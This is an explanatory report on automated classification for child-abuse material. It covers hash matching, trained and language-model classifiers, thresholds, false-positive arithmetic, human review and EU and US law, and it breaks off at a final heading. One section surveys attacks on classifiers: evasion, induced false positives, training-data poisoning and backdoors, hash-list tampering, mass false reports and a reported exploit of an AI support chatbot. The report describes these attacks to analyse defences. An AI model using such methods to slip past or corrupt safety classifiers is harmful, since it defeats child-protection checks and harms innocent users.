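# False positives, human review and adversarial attacks in automated mass content classification

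## How automated classifiers decide about content at scale

Automated content classification is the sorting of text, images, video and other files by software, usually so that an organisation can find the small share of material that breaks a law or a rule. The program, called a classifier, assigns each item to a category, in most cases by giving it a score. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, companies first used such tools against spam and banned words, and later against copies of known child abuse images and terrorist material. In 2017 Facebook still described its use of AI against extremist content as "fairly recent". A year later Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the Islamic State and Al Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. During the pandemic fewer human moderators were available and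 platforms relied more on the software, a change that in EFF's view became permanent.

There is far more content than people could review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content between January and June 2026, and says it found over 97 percent of them before any user complained. Google says automated detection found 99.57 percent of the content it reported to the US clearinghouse for such material in the second half of 2025. These figures cover content the companies acted on or reported, but don't measure how much of it the software judged correctly.

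Similar classifiers are used in four settings. Social platforms such as Instagram check posts, advertisements and accounts. Other services scan private emails and chats. EU rules let services such as Gmail and Outlook search unencrypted messages for abuse images, provided that a person verifies a suspected case before it goes to the authorities, as bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* explains. Guard models are classifiers that screen what users type into an AI model and what the model produces. Google's *What is CSAM?* (child sexual abuse material) lists protections for both inputs and outputs among the safeguards for its generative models. Public bodies also use classifiers to sort documents. The commander of Wyoming's task force on internet crimes against children credits Google's tools with changing how his unit triages incoming tips and digital evidence.

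### From upload to flag

One family's photos passed through nearly every stage of such a system. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his son's swollen genitals to track an infection. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (The New York Times, 2022) identifies him only as Mark. A nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's Android phone had backed up the photos to Google's servers, and Google treats such backups as uploads, which it scans.

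Hash matching is the simpler of the two checks that Google runs. It compares a file's numerical fingerprint, or hash, with those of known material. An ordinary file hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so platforms use image hashes, which change little when someone crops or recompresses a picture. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009, is the best-known example. This tolerance can also cause errors, because image hashing by design matches files that are not identical, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) points out. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) illustrates the difficulty with three versions of one post. The first carries a false health headline, the second is a screenshot of it with a menu bar on top, and the third looks almost the same, but two changed words make the headline true. If the matching is too loose, the platform also removes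 the true post, and if it is too strict, the screenshot stays up.

Analysts at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearinghouse to which US companies must report abuse material, review a file at least three times before they add its hash to the shared list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Matching files against the list is useful because offenders circulate the same files for years. Of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025, only 48 percent were unique. In *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, Google's own account of its process, Jasper (2022) writes that about 90 percent of the imagery Google reports matches known material. Platforms do not usually publish the split between known and new material, according to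 Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms*.

Mark's photos were new, so they could not have been on a list of known files. They were flagged by a trained classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples what a category looks like and uses that pattern to classify new files. Google built this one in 2018. The company trained it on suspected abuse images found in users' accounts, along with innocent pictures, so that it would not flag babies in the bath or children running through sprinklers. This is called novel-material detection, and unlike a list of known files, it can lead investigators to a child whom nobody has yet identified. However, the classifier only estimates whether a file belongs to the category, while hash matching checks the file against a list. The distinction between new and known material has also held up European negotiators.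 As of late November 2026, they had not settled whether a permanent law should let providers scan for new material and grooming, the anoni.net community writes in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026).

A language-model classifier uses a large general-purpose model that receives an item, often with a written rule, and returns a judgement. Its owners can often change what it looks for by rewording the instruction, whereas they generally have to retrain an ordinary classifier on newly collected examples. The model can also combine clues that mean little individually. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, describes a fake shop that the company's newer systems caught by combining a real sporting-goods logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Meta has since added language-model detection for advertisements that look harmless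 but covertly steer people to abuse material elsewhere. A fingerprint of such an ad would probably reveal nothing. The model can also give a reason for its judgement, but that reason is just more output and doesn't prove how the model reached the judgement.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A trained classifier typically returns a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose a threshold above which the system acts or sends the item to a person. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) describes a system with two thresholds on one model, in which the platform automatically removes anything that scores over 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review. A score of 0.99 expresses the model's confidence and does not mean that the model is right 99 times in 100. A platform may set these thresholds according to the errors it will tolerate or how much its reviewers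 can handle. At Meta, one model makes the prediction and a separate system uses it to delete the item, demote it or queue it for review.

Mark's photo was a false positive, an item that the system flags as a violation although it isn't one. An abuse image that scores below the threshold and stays in someone's account is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Suppose that a classifier flags 1,000 photos, of which 950 show abuse and 50 do not. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are violations, is 95 percent. If the operator raises the threshold until the classifier flags only 600 photos, 594 of them abusive, precision rises to 99 percent and false positives fall from 50 to six, but the classifier misses 356 abuse images that it flagged at the lower threshold.

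Precision is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent items that the system flags. Jasper calls Google's rate "extremely low" but gives no number. Even a very low rate can produce many wrong flags when the base rate is tiny, meaning that very few of the scanned items break the rules.

Whether Mark's photo was a false positive is also disputed. The San Francisco police concluded that no crime had occurred, and Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor interviewed by The New York Times, agreed that medical images do not qualify as abuse material, but Google stood by its decision. The number of errors therefore depends on whose judgement counts as correct. A company that checks its classifier against its own reviewers' decisions would probably have counted this case as a correct detection.

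### Advice and decision

Some classifiers only help human reviewers decide. Google's *Fighting child sexual abuse online* describes its Content Safety API, a tool for other organisations that puts the images most likely to show abuse at the front of the review queue. Reviewers then check the images to confirm whether they show abuse. A wrong score wastes some of a reviewer's time or delays their review of an urgent image.

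Elsewhere the classifier is the primary decision mechanism, and its output takes effect without a human deciding first. Meta removes millions of posts and accounts every day, most of them automatically, according to its *How technology detects violations*. Software can also decide to leave a post up. When a user reports a post that the technology can analyse, Meta says the technology will "automatically take action — or not", so a false negative can remain up after a complaint without anyone having read it. With TSPA's two thresholds, the same model can decide at 0.995 and advise at 0.85. In TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a close hash match leads either to automatic removal or to a reviewer who confirms it.

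Google says specialist staff check every newly detected image before it is reported, so its classifier had only an advisory role when it flagged Mark. The reviewers agreed with the classifier, and Google's head of child safety told The New York Times that they had seen no rash or redness in the photos. *United States v. Wilson* (Berzon, 2021), a federal appeals court opinion, describes a case in which Google reported images without human review. In 2015 Google's hash matching identified four attachments in Luke Wilson's email, and Google automatically reported them to NCMEC without any employee opening them. Officers later found the same four images on a thumb drive, among thousands of others. The automatic report was therefore accurate, while the reviewed report about Mark was a false positive. Two cases can't establish error rates, but matching an image against a vetted list is far easier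 than judging what a parent meant by a photograph, which remains difficult even with a human reviewer.

### After the flag

Two days after he took the pictures, Mark's phone notified him that Google had disabled his account over "harmful content" that might be illegal. A link led to a list of possible reasons. He lost his email, his contacts, the photos of his son's first years and, because Google was also his mobile carrier, his phone number. He appealed and explained the infection. Google rejected the appeal a few days later without giving a reason.

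By then the case had gone beyond Google. When Google confirms abuse material, it locks the account, searches it for more and reports to NCMEC, which may pass the report to the police. San Francisco investigators obtained a search warrant within a week of the photos. Mark learned of the warrant from a letter in December 2021, after the investigator had closed the case.

Reviewers' decisions also affect later detection. Meta trains its enforcement technology on them, and Google adds newly confirmed images to the hash set. Correct decisions improve detection, but a mistaken confirmation can become a positive training example or a hash that flags the same innocent photo wherever it appears again. The New York Times reports no such use of Mark's pictures, but his wife deleted her copies in case Apple flagged her too. Their son was among the more than 4,260 potential new child victims NCMEC counted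 for 2021.

### Five places where a person may look

A human being can enter this sequence at five points, with different evidence and different powers at each.

| Point of review | What the reviewer can see | What the reviewer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Before action | The flagged item, the policy, sometimes background that the platform supplies | Everything: a "no" here prevents the removal, the suspension and the report |
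| After action | The item, the rest of the account, patterns across many decisions | The removal or suspension, but not the effects of a report already sent |
| On appeal | The same, plus the user's explanation and documents | The removal or suspension, if the reviewer accepts the explanation |
| Outside body | The file that the platform hands over, submissions from the public | Individual decisions within its mandate; on wider policy it can only recommend |
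| Police or prosecutor | Whatever a warrant reaches, and the people involved | The criminal case, but not the account ban |

The first reviewer has the most power, often with the least information. Meta's reviewers work through a queue of posts. Meta's *How review teams work* describes how the company sometimes adds background, such as the fact that a community has reclaimed a slur, or escalates a post to specialists. Neither measure would have let a reviewer see that a paediatrician had requested Mark's photo.

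Seeing more of a user's files doesn't necessarily help reviewers. According to EFF, Google employees went through Mark's entire collection of family and friend photos after the flag and found a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Google counted it against him. Mark could no longer open the file, but he thought it probably showed a morning at home with his wife and son.

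An appeal is the user's first chance to supply the missing context, if somebody reads it. Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. But AI increasingly handles appeals as well as bans at Meta, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting. Both can be true if few appeals reach the final decision.

The Oversight Board, a panel Meta funds to review some of its content decisions, spent years asking for authority over account bans before it got a pilot case. According to WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?*, the board upheld the ban in that case, on an account that had made severe threats of violence, but recorded "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts.

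The police saw more than anyone else. Their warrant covered Mark's searches, location history, messages and files, and they cleared him. When Mark asked the investigator to tell Google, the investigator said there was nothing he could do. Mark appealed again with the police report attached, and Google still refused. The law also limits what police can see. In Wilson's case, Berzon held that an officer needed a warrant to open attachments that no one at Google had viewed.

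### Where an attacker can enter

Attackers can target the system at four points, and the content itself is the most exposed because anyone who can post controls it. Evasion means altering content so that a finished classifier misses it. TSPA mentions slight edits to images, changed audio speed and added visual clutter; the usual defenses are image hashes and repeated retraining. An attacker can also induce a false positive by causing the system to flag an innocent item or person. This doesn't require fooling the classifier, because a correct match on a file doesn't show how the file got there. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Mark Russo, an app developer, lost his Google accounts after he uploaded a widely used AI dataset that, unknown to him, contained abuse images. Nobody had targeted him, but an attacker would want the same effect on an innocent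 account holder.

Attackers can also corrupt the data from which a classifier learns, which is called poisoning. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a feature chosen by the attacker. Platforms are vulnerable to poisoning because they train classifiers on what users post and report. TSPA cites an Arabic-language campaign on Twitter that got its advertisements past the spam filter by surrounding them with large amounts of respectable-looking content. Labels drawn from user reports carry a similar risk, since people have used false reports to harass others. Labels from trained moderators are more reliable.

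An attacker might also target the list of known material. Anyone who added an innocent picture's fingerprint to the list could get that picture flagged at every company that trusts it, up to 78 in NCMEC's case. NCMEC's repeated reviews guard against this, as does Google's practice of checking every outside fingerprint itself before using it.

Finally, attackers can target the review system instead of the classifier. This system includes the people, tools, queues, records and contractors a platform uses to check flags and appeals. Coordinated groups file mass reports against users who have broken no rule, or flood the appeals queue until genuine appeals stall. Instagram users have described scammers who used false reports to get their accounts suspended, hoping to take over the usernames and sell them. According to 凤凰网科技, hackers exploited a flaw in Meta's AI support chatbot in May 2026 to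 attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, including an Obama-era White House account.

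## Calculating false alarms and the work of reviewing them

How many of a classifier's flags are wrong depends on the base rate, the false-positive rate and the detection rate, which is the share of violating items that the classifier flags. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the three into precision:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

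The numerator is the share of all scanned items that are correctly flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged at all, correctly or wrongly. If one item in a million is a violation, each of the other 999,999 could cause a false alarm.

### Microsoft's 9.6 billion items

Microsoft is one of the few companies that disclose how much they scan. In 2024 it processed 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified just over 26,000 as abuse material, about one in 370,000. These figures appear in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers voluntary scanning under the EU's temporary rules.

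Suppose the true total was 26,000 and a classifier caught all of it. With a false-positive rate of 1 in a million, the classifier would also flag 9,600 innocent items, and 73 percent of its flags would be correct. At 1 in 100,000, it would flag 96,000 innocent items, and only 21 percent of its flags would be correct. At 5 percent, a rate that would seem respectable in many other settings, it would flag 480 million innocent items.

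| False-positive rate | False alarms in a year | Precision | Review time at one minute per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 9,600 | 73% | 160 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 96,000 | 21% | 1,600 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.6 million | 0.27% | 160,000 hours |
| 5 in 100 | 480 million | 0.005% | 8 million hours |

However, 26,000 is only what Microsoft found, and the true total is unknown. Of the five companies that reported to the Commission, only Google and Yubo, a social app for young people, mentioned classifiers for new material, so Microsoft's count probably leaves out most uncatalogued images. If the true total were ten times higher and the classifier still caught everything, precision at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would rise from 21 to 73 percent. At a rate of 5 percent, the higher total would hardly matter, because only about one flag in 1,850 would be correct.

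At these base rates, confusing precision with the false-positive rate leads to large errors. The Commission writes that Thorn, a non-profit that sells detection software, can set its classifier to 99 percent precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". A single test can produce both figures only if at least 9 percent of the test items were abuse material. On Microsoft's traffic, a 0.1 percent false-positive rate would give a precision of 0.27 percent, and 99 percent precision would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 37 million.

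Critics of scanning may have made the same mistake in the other direction. *Leak on chat control*, a post on the site of Patrick Breyer, a prominent opponent of the EU proposal, reports that the Commission expected 1 in 10 conversations flagged for grooming to be innocent, according to a leaked record. In Computer Weekly's *Protecting children by scanning encrypted messages is ‘magical thinking’, says Cambridge professor*, Ross Anderson cites a Commission assumption of 10 percent false positives and arrives at a billion false alarms. A billion is a tenth of ten billion messages, so Anderson seems to have applied the 10 percent to everything scanned. If the Commission meant a tenth of the flags, there would be one false alarm for every nine correct flags, however many messages the system scanned. The error ratios that Google, Meta and Yubo report are also shares of flagged or actioned items,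 so it would be wrong to enter them in the formula as false-positive rates.

### Reviewer hours

Reviewing 480 million false alarms at one minute each takes 8 million hours. A reviewer who works 1,600 hours a year can get through 96,000 items, so the job needs 5,000 reviewers. Each would find about five real abuse images in a year. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a single reviewer could handle the false alarms.

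The one-minute figure is an assumption. If reviewers needed ten seconds per item, about 830 people could do the work. But a second review of every item would double the staff, and a hard case may take far longer than a minute. The estimate also leaves out appeals and any work by police on errors that reviewers miss.

### Moving the threshold

An operator facing this workload can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the scanner will then miss more abusive messages. *Unprovoked mass surveillance*, an article from the German technology publisher Heise, gives figures for a hypothetical scanner that looks for unknown abuse material in chats. The scanner raises over 200 false alarms for each abusive message it finds if it catches 80 percent of them, and 75 if it catches only 40 percent.

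Out of 1,000 abusive messages, the first setting therefore finds 800 and raises at least 160,000 false alarms, while the second finds 400 and raises 30,000. The higher threshold saves more than 2,000 hours of review at one minute per item, but it misses another 400 abusive messages. Finding those 400 would have raised about 325 false alarms per message, more than four times as many as for the first 400. The last few points of detection usually add the most false alarms per abusive message found, because they come from the range of scores where innocent and abusive items overlap most.

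Hash matching involves the same choice. PhotoDNA measures the distance between two fingerprints, and the operator sets the maximum distance that counts as a match. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, tested different maximums on 2,000 photos of cheerleaders in similar poses. At 50, PhotoDNA recognised fewer than half of the copies after ordinary JPEG compression. At 100 it recognised about 91 percent, but copies with nine rows cropped from the edge matched reliably only at a maximum somewhere between 225 and 250. Raising the maximum also produces more false matches between pictures that merely look alike. Steinebach knows of no official setting, so a false-positive rate for PhotoDNA means little without the maximum distance used.

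### Adding a second check

A second check can remove false alarms with far fewer added misses, if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a second classifier is added to the Microsoft example, which had 96,000 false alarms, and that it confirms every real violation but wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent items. If its errors are independent of the first classifier's, it will wrongly flag 1 percent of those 96,000 items too, leaving 960 false alarms and raising precision from 21 to 96 percent.

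Now suppose that both classifiers were trained on the same labelled pictures and both mistake bath photos for abuse. The second could wrongly flag only 1 percent of all innocent items but still flag 90 percent of the innocent items that the first wrongly flagged. In that case, 86,400 false alarms would remain and precision would be 23 percent. To find out how much a second check helps, an operator therefore has to measure its errors on items that the first check has already flagged.

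Human reviewers are also a less independent check when they see only what the classifier saw. Google's staff, like the classifier, looked at the photo of Mark's son without seeing the doctor's request, and they reached the same conclusion. They would have been a more independent check if they had seen the messages between the family and the clinic.

In 2021, Apple announced a system for detecting matches among photos uploaded to iCloud, which it later withdrew. The system combined several checks, three of which are listed in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on users' devices. Apple would learn nothing until an account had at least thirty matches. A second, secret hash function on Apple's servers would then compare the images again, and an Apple employee would review those that still matched. Keeping the second function secret makes it hard for an attacker to craft a picture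 that fools both, but it helps less against accidental look-alikes, since both functions compare what pictures look like. The employee is probably the most independent check of the three, because a person can recognize a picture of a flower even if both hashes match. *Bugs in our Pockets* also warns that Apple could lower the threshold of thirty under government pressure.

### "One in a trillion"

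One of the two "one in a trillion" claims for hash matching comes from Apple's thirty-match rule. Apple (2021) compared 100 million innocent photos with fingerprints from NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. For safety, it then assumed a rate of 1 in a million. Apple calls this a margin of two orders of magnitude, but the factor is only 33. At the assumed rate, an account with a million photos would produce one false match on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least thirty in one account is far below one in a trillion, and still below it with five million photos. The one-in-a-trillion figure is therefore calculated for whole accounts, whereas the rate Apple measured for single images was 3 in 100 million.

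The calculation is sound if the errors are independent, but someone who takes thirty nearly identical shots of one scene could get thirty false matches at once. *ftpsi parameters*, a technical critique of the design by the privacy group Open Privacy, objects that Apple disclosed nothing about most of its test photos and that the hash function may not treat all kinds of image alike. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later found this unevenness in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. They computed Apple's hash for unmodified photos of human faces and, after about 65,000 photos, had several pairs of different pictures with identical hashes. In theory this should take some 280 trillion attempts. Apple reproduced their results. The results undermine the assumption that errors fall evenly across people's photos, but they don't translate directly into a false-positive rate, because 65,000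 faces make about two billion possible pairs, whereas a scanner compares each photo with a fixed list.

The other trillion claim is about PhotoDNA. Steinebach traces it to an NCMEC study and suspects that it mixes testing with mathematical assumptions. The Commission gives a different figure, at most 1 in 50 billion "on the basis of testing", and cites 2019 testimony by Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, Farid did not explain how he arrived at this figure, and they know of no independent evaluation that confirms it. The figure may have started as a target. The interviewer on SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021) recalled 1 in 50 billion as one of the original requirements for the tool, along with analysing an image in under two milliseconds.

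Testing either figure directly would take an enormous number of images. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if a test of *n* items produces no errors, we can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. Confirming a rate of 1 in 50 billion would therefore take 150 billion innocent images with no false matches, which is almost 16 years of traffic at Microsoft's 2024 level. Confirming 1 in a trillion would take more than 300 years at that level.

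The true rate may still be very low. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* says that critics made the same predictions about PhotoDNA years ago and that "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". Microsoft's figures are compatible with a very low rate. If the 26,000 items it identified include every automatic match, at most 26,000 were false, and the false-positive rate was at most about 2.7 in a million. If Microsoft counted only matches that its staff had confirmed, the rate could have been higher. The Commission does not say which matches Microsoft counted, and Microsoft told it that the data were insufficient to calculate an error rate.

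### Measuring errors on unseen material

A good record for hash matching is weak evidence about classifiers that look for new images, and the two sides disagree about even the rough size of those classifiers' error rates. In an open letter in December 2026, more than 600 researchers claimed that nobody can currently build a reliable detector for unknown material with error rates below a few percent, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. At that rate, routine scanning would expose the data of millions of people to review, according to the letter's signatories in The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Separating fact from fiction* counters that tools for unknown material are becoming "increasingly sophisticated and effective", but also calls for human oversight and redress for false positives.

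Neither side has much public data. The Canadian Centre asked the signatories of an earlier letter how they could predict millions of errors a day while complaining that no open evaluation existed. The question is fair, but it applies equally to claims that the tools work well. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open secret that "no one can say how well those algorithms work", because developers publish so little about the algorithms' performance.

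In *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Internet Policy Review, September 2026), Vera Wilde, a researcher at Berlin's Charité hospital, argues that better documentation would not solve the problem, because nobody can establish the accuracy of novel-material detection beforehand, even in principle. Scanning everyone instead of suspects lowers the base rate, but better models, higher thresholds and more reviewers can partly offset this. She considers searching for unknown material a different problem, because a hash matcher can be checked against the list of confirmed images, while no such list can exist for images that nobody has seen.

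She supports this with a result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work with Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them belong to species that appear only once in the catch. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 50 in 1,000, or 5 percent. The naturalist can estimate how much is still unseen but not what it looks like. Even this estimate assumes that the population stays the same, an assumption Wilde calls generous when offenders are trying to avoid detection.

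Wilde's example comes from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, where cybercrime prosecutors already work at capacity. Their unit tested research classifiers on seized material and found false-positive rates of 5 to 7 percent. Some of the wrongly flagged pictures showed flowers. Wilde attributes such errors to shortcut learning, in which a model picks up any pattern that happens to go with the label in its training data. She considers seized material a favourable case, since investigators already had grounds for suspicion. But the developers had tuned these systems to miss as little as possible, accepting more false alarms. At a rate of 5 percent, Microsoft's traffic would produce 480 million false alarms, but this is not a forecast, because a messaging service would choose a much higher threshold.

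The argument about the answer sheet also has a gap, because an image can be new to a classifier without being new to everyone. Developers can train a model on material found before a certain date and test it on images that police confirmed later. Good and Turing's result is about counting categories, and it doesn't rule out that a model can recognise a new example of a category it has learned. However, such a test contains only abuse that somebody eventually found. The comparison with unseen species still holds for material that is never discovered, since it can't be included in the test.

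Specificity, the share of innocent items that a classifier correctly passes, can be measured on innocent items, which are plentiful. *One Law, Two Problems* (Wilde, 2026) says that measuring it requires labelled examples of the material that is missing, but that is true of the detection rate, not of specificity. Once a system is running, an operator can have people check a random sample of its flags. Suppose that the system flagged 122,000 of 9.6 billion items and that 21 percent of the sample is abuse. About 96,000 of the flags were then false, which gives a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. A sample of 10,000 flags would put the precision, the share of flags that are correct, within about one percentage point, assuming that the reviewers judge correctly.

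Misses are much harder to estimate. If the classifier misses 5,200 of the 26,000 abuse images, one in every 1.8 million items it passed is an abuse image. To find 100 of them by random sampling, reviewers would have to look at about 185 million items, which would take more than 1,900 people a year at one minute per item. They would also be opening the private messages of people nobody suspects. The operator can reduce the work by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, but this finds few of the images that the classifier scored very low.

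Images from offenders who adapt are likely to be among those low-scoring ones. For example, a classifier might make 20,000 correct flags and 200 false ones, a precision of 99 percent. If offenders then change how they alter their images, and correct flags fall to 5,000 while false flags stay at 200, precision in the checked sample is still 96 percent. The operator would notice the drop in flags but couldn't tell from it whether offenders were evading the classifier or people were sharing less abuse material. A sample of unflagged items would probably be too small to show which had happened. Offenders who move to another service don't appear in either sample.

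Wilde proposes that no authority should order novel-material detection until somebody has registered a plan for validating it. The plan would have to specify who establishes which items are abuse, how they do it, against what baseline and on what schedule. Operators could already write most of the plan for false positives, using samples of their own flags. For misses, they would also need evidence from outside the system, such as victims' reports and seized devices, which covers only abuse that comes to light.

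## What laws and courts require of human review

None of the main laws on automated classification in the European Union and the United States sets a maximum error rate. EU laws require human review of some decisions and give users ways to challenge them, while US federal law lets companies decide whether to use human review.

| Law | When a person has to review | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
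| Digital Services Act (EU) | When a user of an online platform complains about a decision | The platform |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 (EU) | Usually when someone contests a wholly automated decision with serious effects | The organisation that made the decision, which can be the supplier of a score |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 (EU) | While a high-risk system is in use | The developer for the design, the organisation using it for the staffing |
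| Message-scanning regulation (EU) | Before a provider reports new material or suspected grooming | The provider |
| Federal reporting law (US) | No requirement | Often nobody, because providers have wide immunity |

### Removals and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, lets a company use a classifier to remove a post or close an account before a person reviews the case. Under Article 17, the company must then send the user a specific statement of reasons that gives the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term at issue and the ways to challenge it. The statement must also disclose whether software detected the content and whether it was used in making the decision. The company doesn't have to reveal the classifier's score or threshold, but its transparency reports must include indicators of the software's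 accuracy.

If Mark, the father in San Francisco, had lived in the EU while the DSA was in force, Google's link to a list of possible reasons would probably not have met the requirements of Article 17.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain, free of charge. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise the decision on each complaint, and the platform may not rely solely on automated means. People who reported a post can use the same procedure if the platform leaves it up, so the duty covers false negatives too. "Supervise" could mean that an employee reads the post and the user's explanation, or that they approve a batch of answers drafted by software. Article 20 doesn't specify how long the reviewer must spend on a complaint or what they must see.

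It also leaves out many people whom a classifier might flag. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that distributes users' content to the public, which excludes private backups, emails and chats. Small companies are also exempt from Article 20. Mark's photos were in a private backup, so he would have been entitled to reasons but probably not to an appeal with human supervision.

A user who loses the complaint can choose an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified, such as Appeals Centre Europe. Article 21 gives these bodies 90 days to decide an ordinary case. The platform pays the fees if the user wins, and a user who loses normally doesn't have to cover the platform's costs. The platform has to take part in good faith, but the decision isn't binding, so a user who wants an enforceable order must go to court.

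Under Article 23, if someone frequently submits manifestly unfounded reports or complaints, a platform must warn them and then stop processing their submissions for a reasonable time. It has to consider how many they sent, what share were unfounded, how serious the abuse was and, where possible, what the sender intended. This should work against one person who files hundreds of false reports, but it's likely to work less well against a coordinated group in which hundreds of accounts file one each, because no single account does so "frequently".

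The platform is responsible for meeting all these duties. Users can claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA, and regulators can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. But a wrong removal does not by itself prove a breach, since a platform can give its reasons, have qualified staff consider the complaint and still get the answer wrong. Once a platform knows about illegal content, it has to act promptly or lose its protection from liability, which gives it a reason to remove content in doubtful cases.

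### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the original decision, not only to the appeal. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

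Losing an account that holds years of email and family photos would probably count as a significant effect, but losing a single post often wouldn't. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to the social network X, which had automatically restricted the reach of a user's account. The court considered the fact that he used the account professionally.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every automated decision. According to guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a token approval isn't enough, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed a related problem in December 2023 (case C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank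 made the decision.

The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that counting only the bank's final step would leave a gap in legal protection, because SCHUFA would escape Article 22 and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

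The ruling concerned credit, so applying it to content classifiers is an inference. The closest parallel would be a company that sells abuse scores to a messaging service whose reviewers nearly always follow them. The seller might then legally be the one making the decision, and so be responsible for it. Proving this would require knowing how often the reviewers depart from the score, and that figure is hard to interpret. If reviewers confirm 99 percent of flags, they may be confirming them with little scrutiny, or 99 percent of the flags may be correct.

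The European Commission's digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law proposed in November 2025, would replace the right in Article 22 of the GDPR with a list of conditions under which wholly automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that a contract can justify such a decision even if a person could have made it instead. The proposal was still under negotiation in late May 2026, when the presidency of the Council of the EU circulated a revised compromise text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a separate law passed in July, amends the AI Act and the EU's rules on aviation safety and machinery but does not change the GDPR.

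### The AI Act's narrow reach

The AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to systems the act classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the developer must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should outweigh it. The organisation using the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

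Article 15 is one of the few legal provisions that directly address attacks on classifiers. It requires protection, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err, whether to evade detection or to cause false positives. Systems that keep learning in use must also be designed to limit the risk that their biased outputs feed back into later training. A platform faces this risk if it trains its classifier on decisions that the classifier influenced.

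However, most content classifiers aren't high-risk under the act. Its list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education, credit, public benefits and policing. It doesn't include moderating content, scanning private messages or using guard models to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Classifiers that filter job applications are on the list, as are those that police use to assess the reliability of evidence.

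It is less clear whether the act's high-risk rules cover document sorting by public bodies. The act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, even in a listed area, and gives software that sorts incoming documents into categories as an example. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, so a tool that arranges police tips by subject might be exempt, but one that ranks the people named in the tips would not be.

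If software remotely identifies a person from biometric data such as a face, the act bars anyone from acting on the identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, according to the copy of Article 14 published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. No comparable rule protects someone whom a content classifier links to child abuse.

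The July amendment also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Other laws still apply in the meantime. The AI Act does not affect the DSA's liability rules, the GDPR or the EU's rules on confidential communications, according to its text in ETO Agora, a collection of AI legislation.

### The lapse and return of EU message scanning

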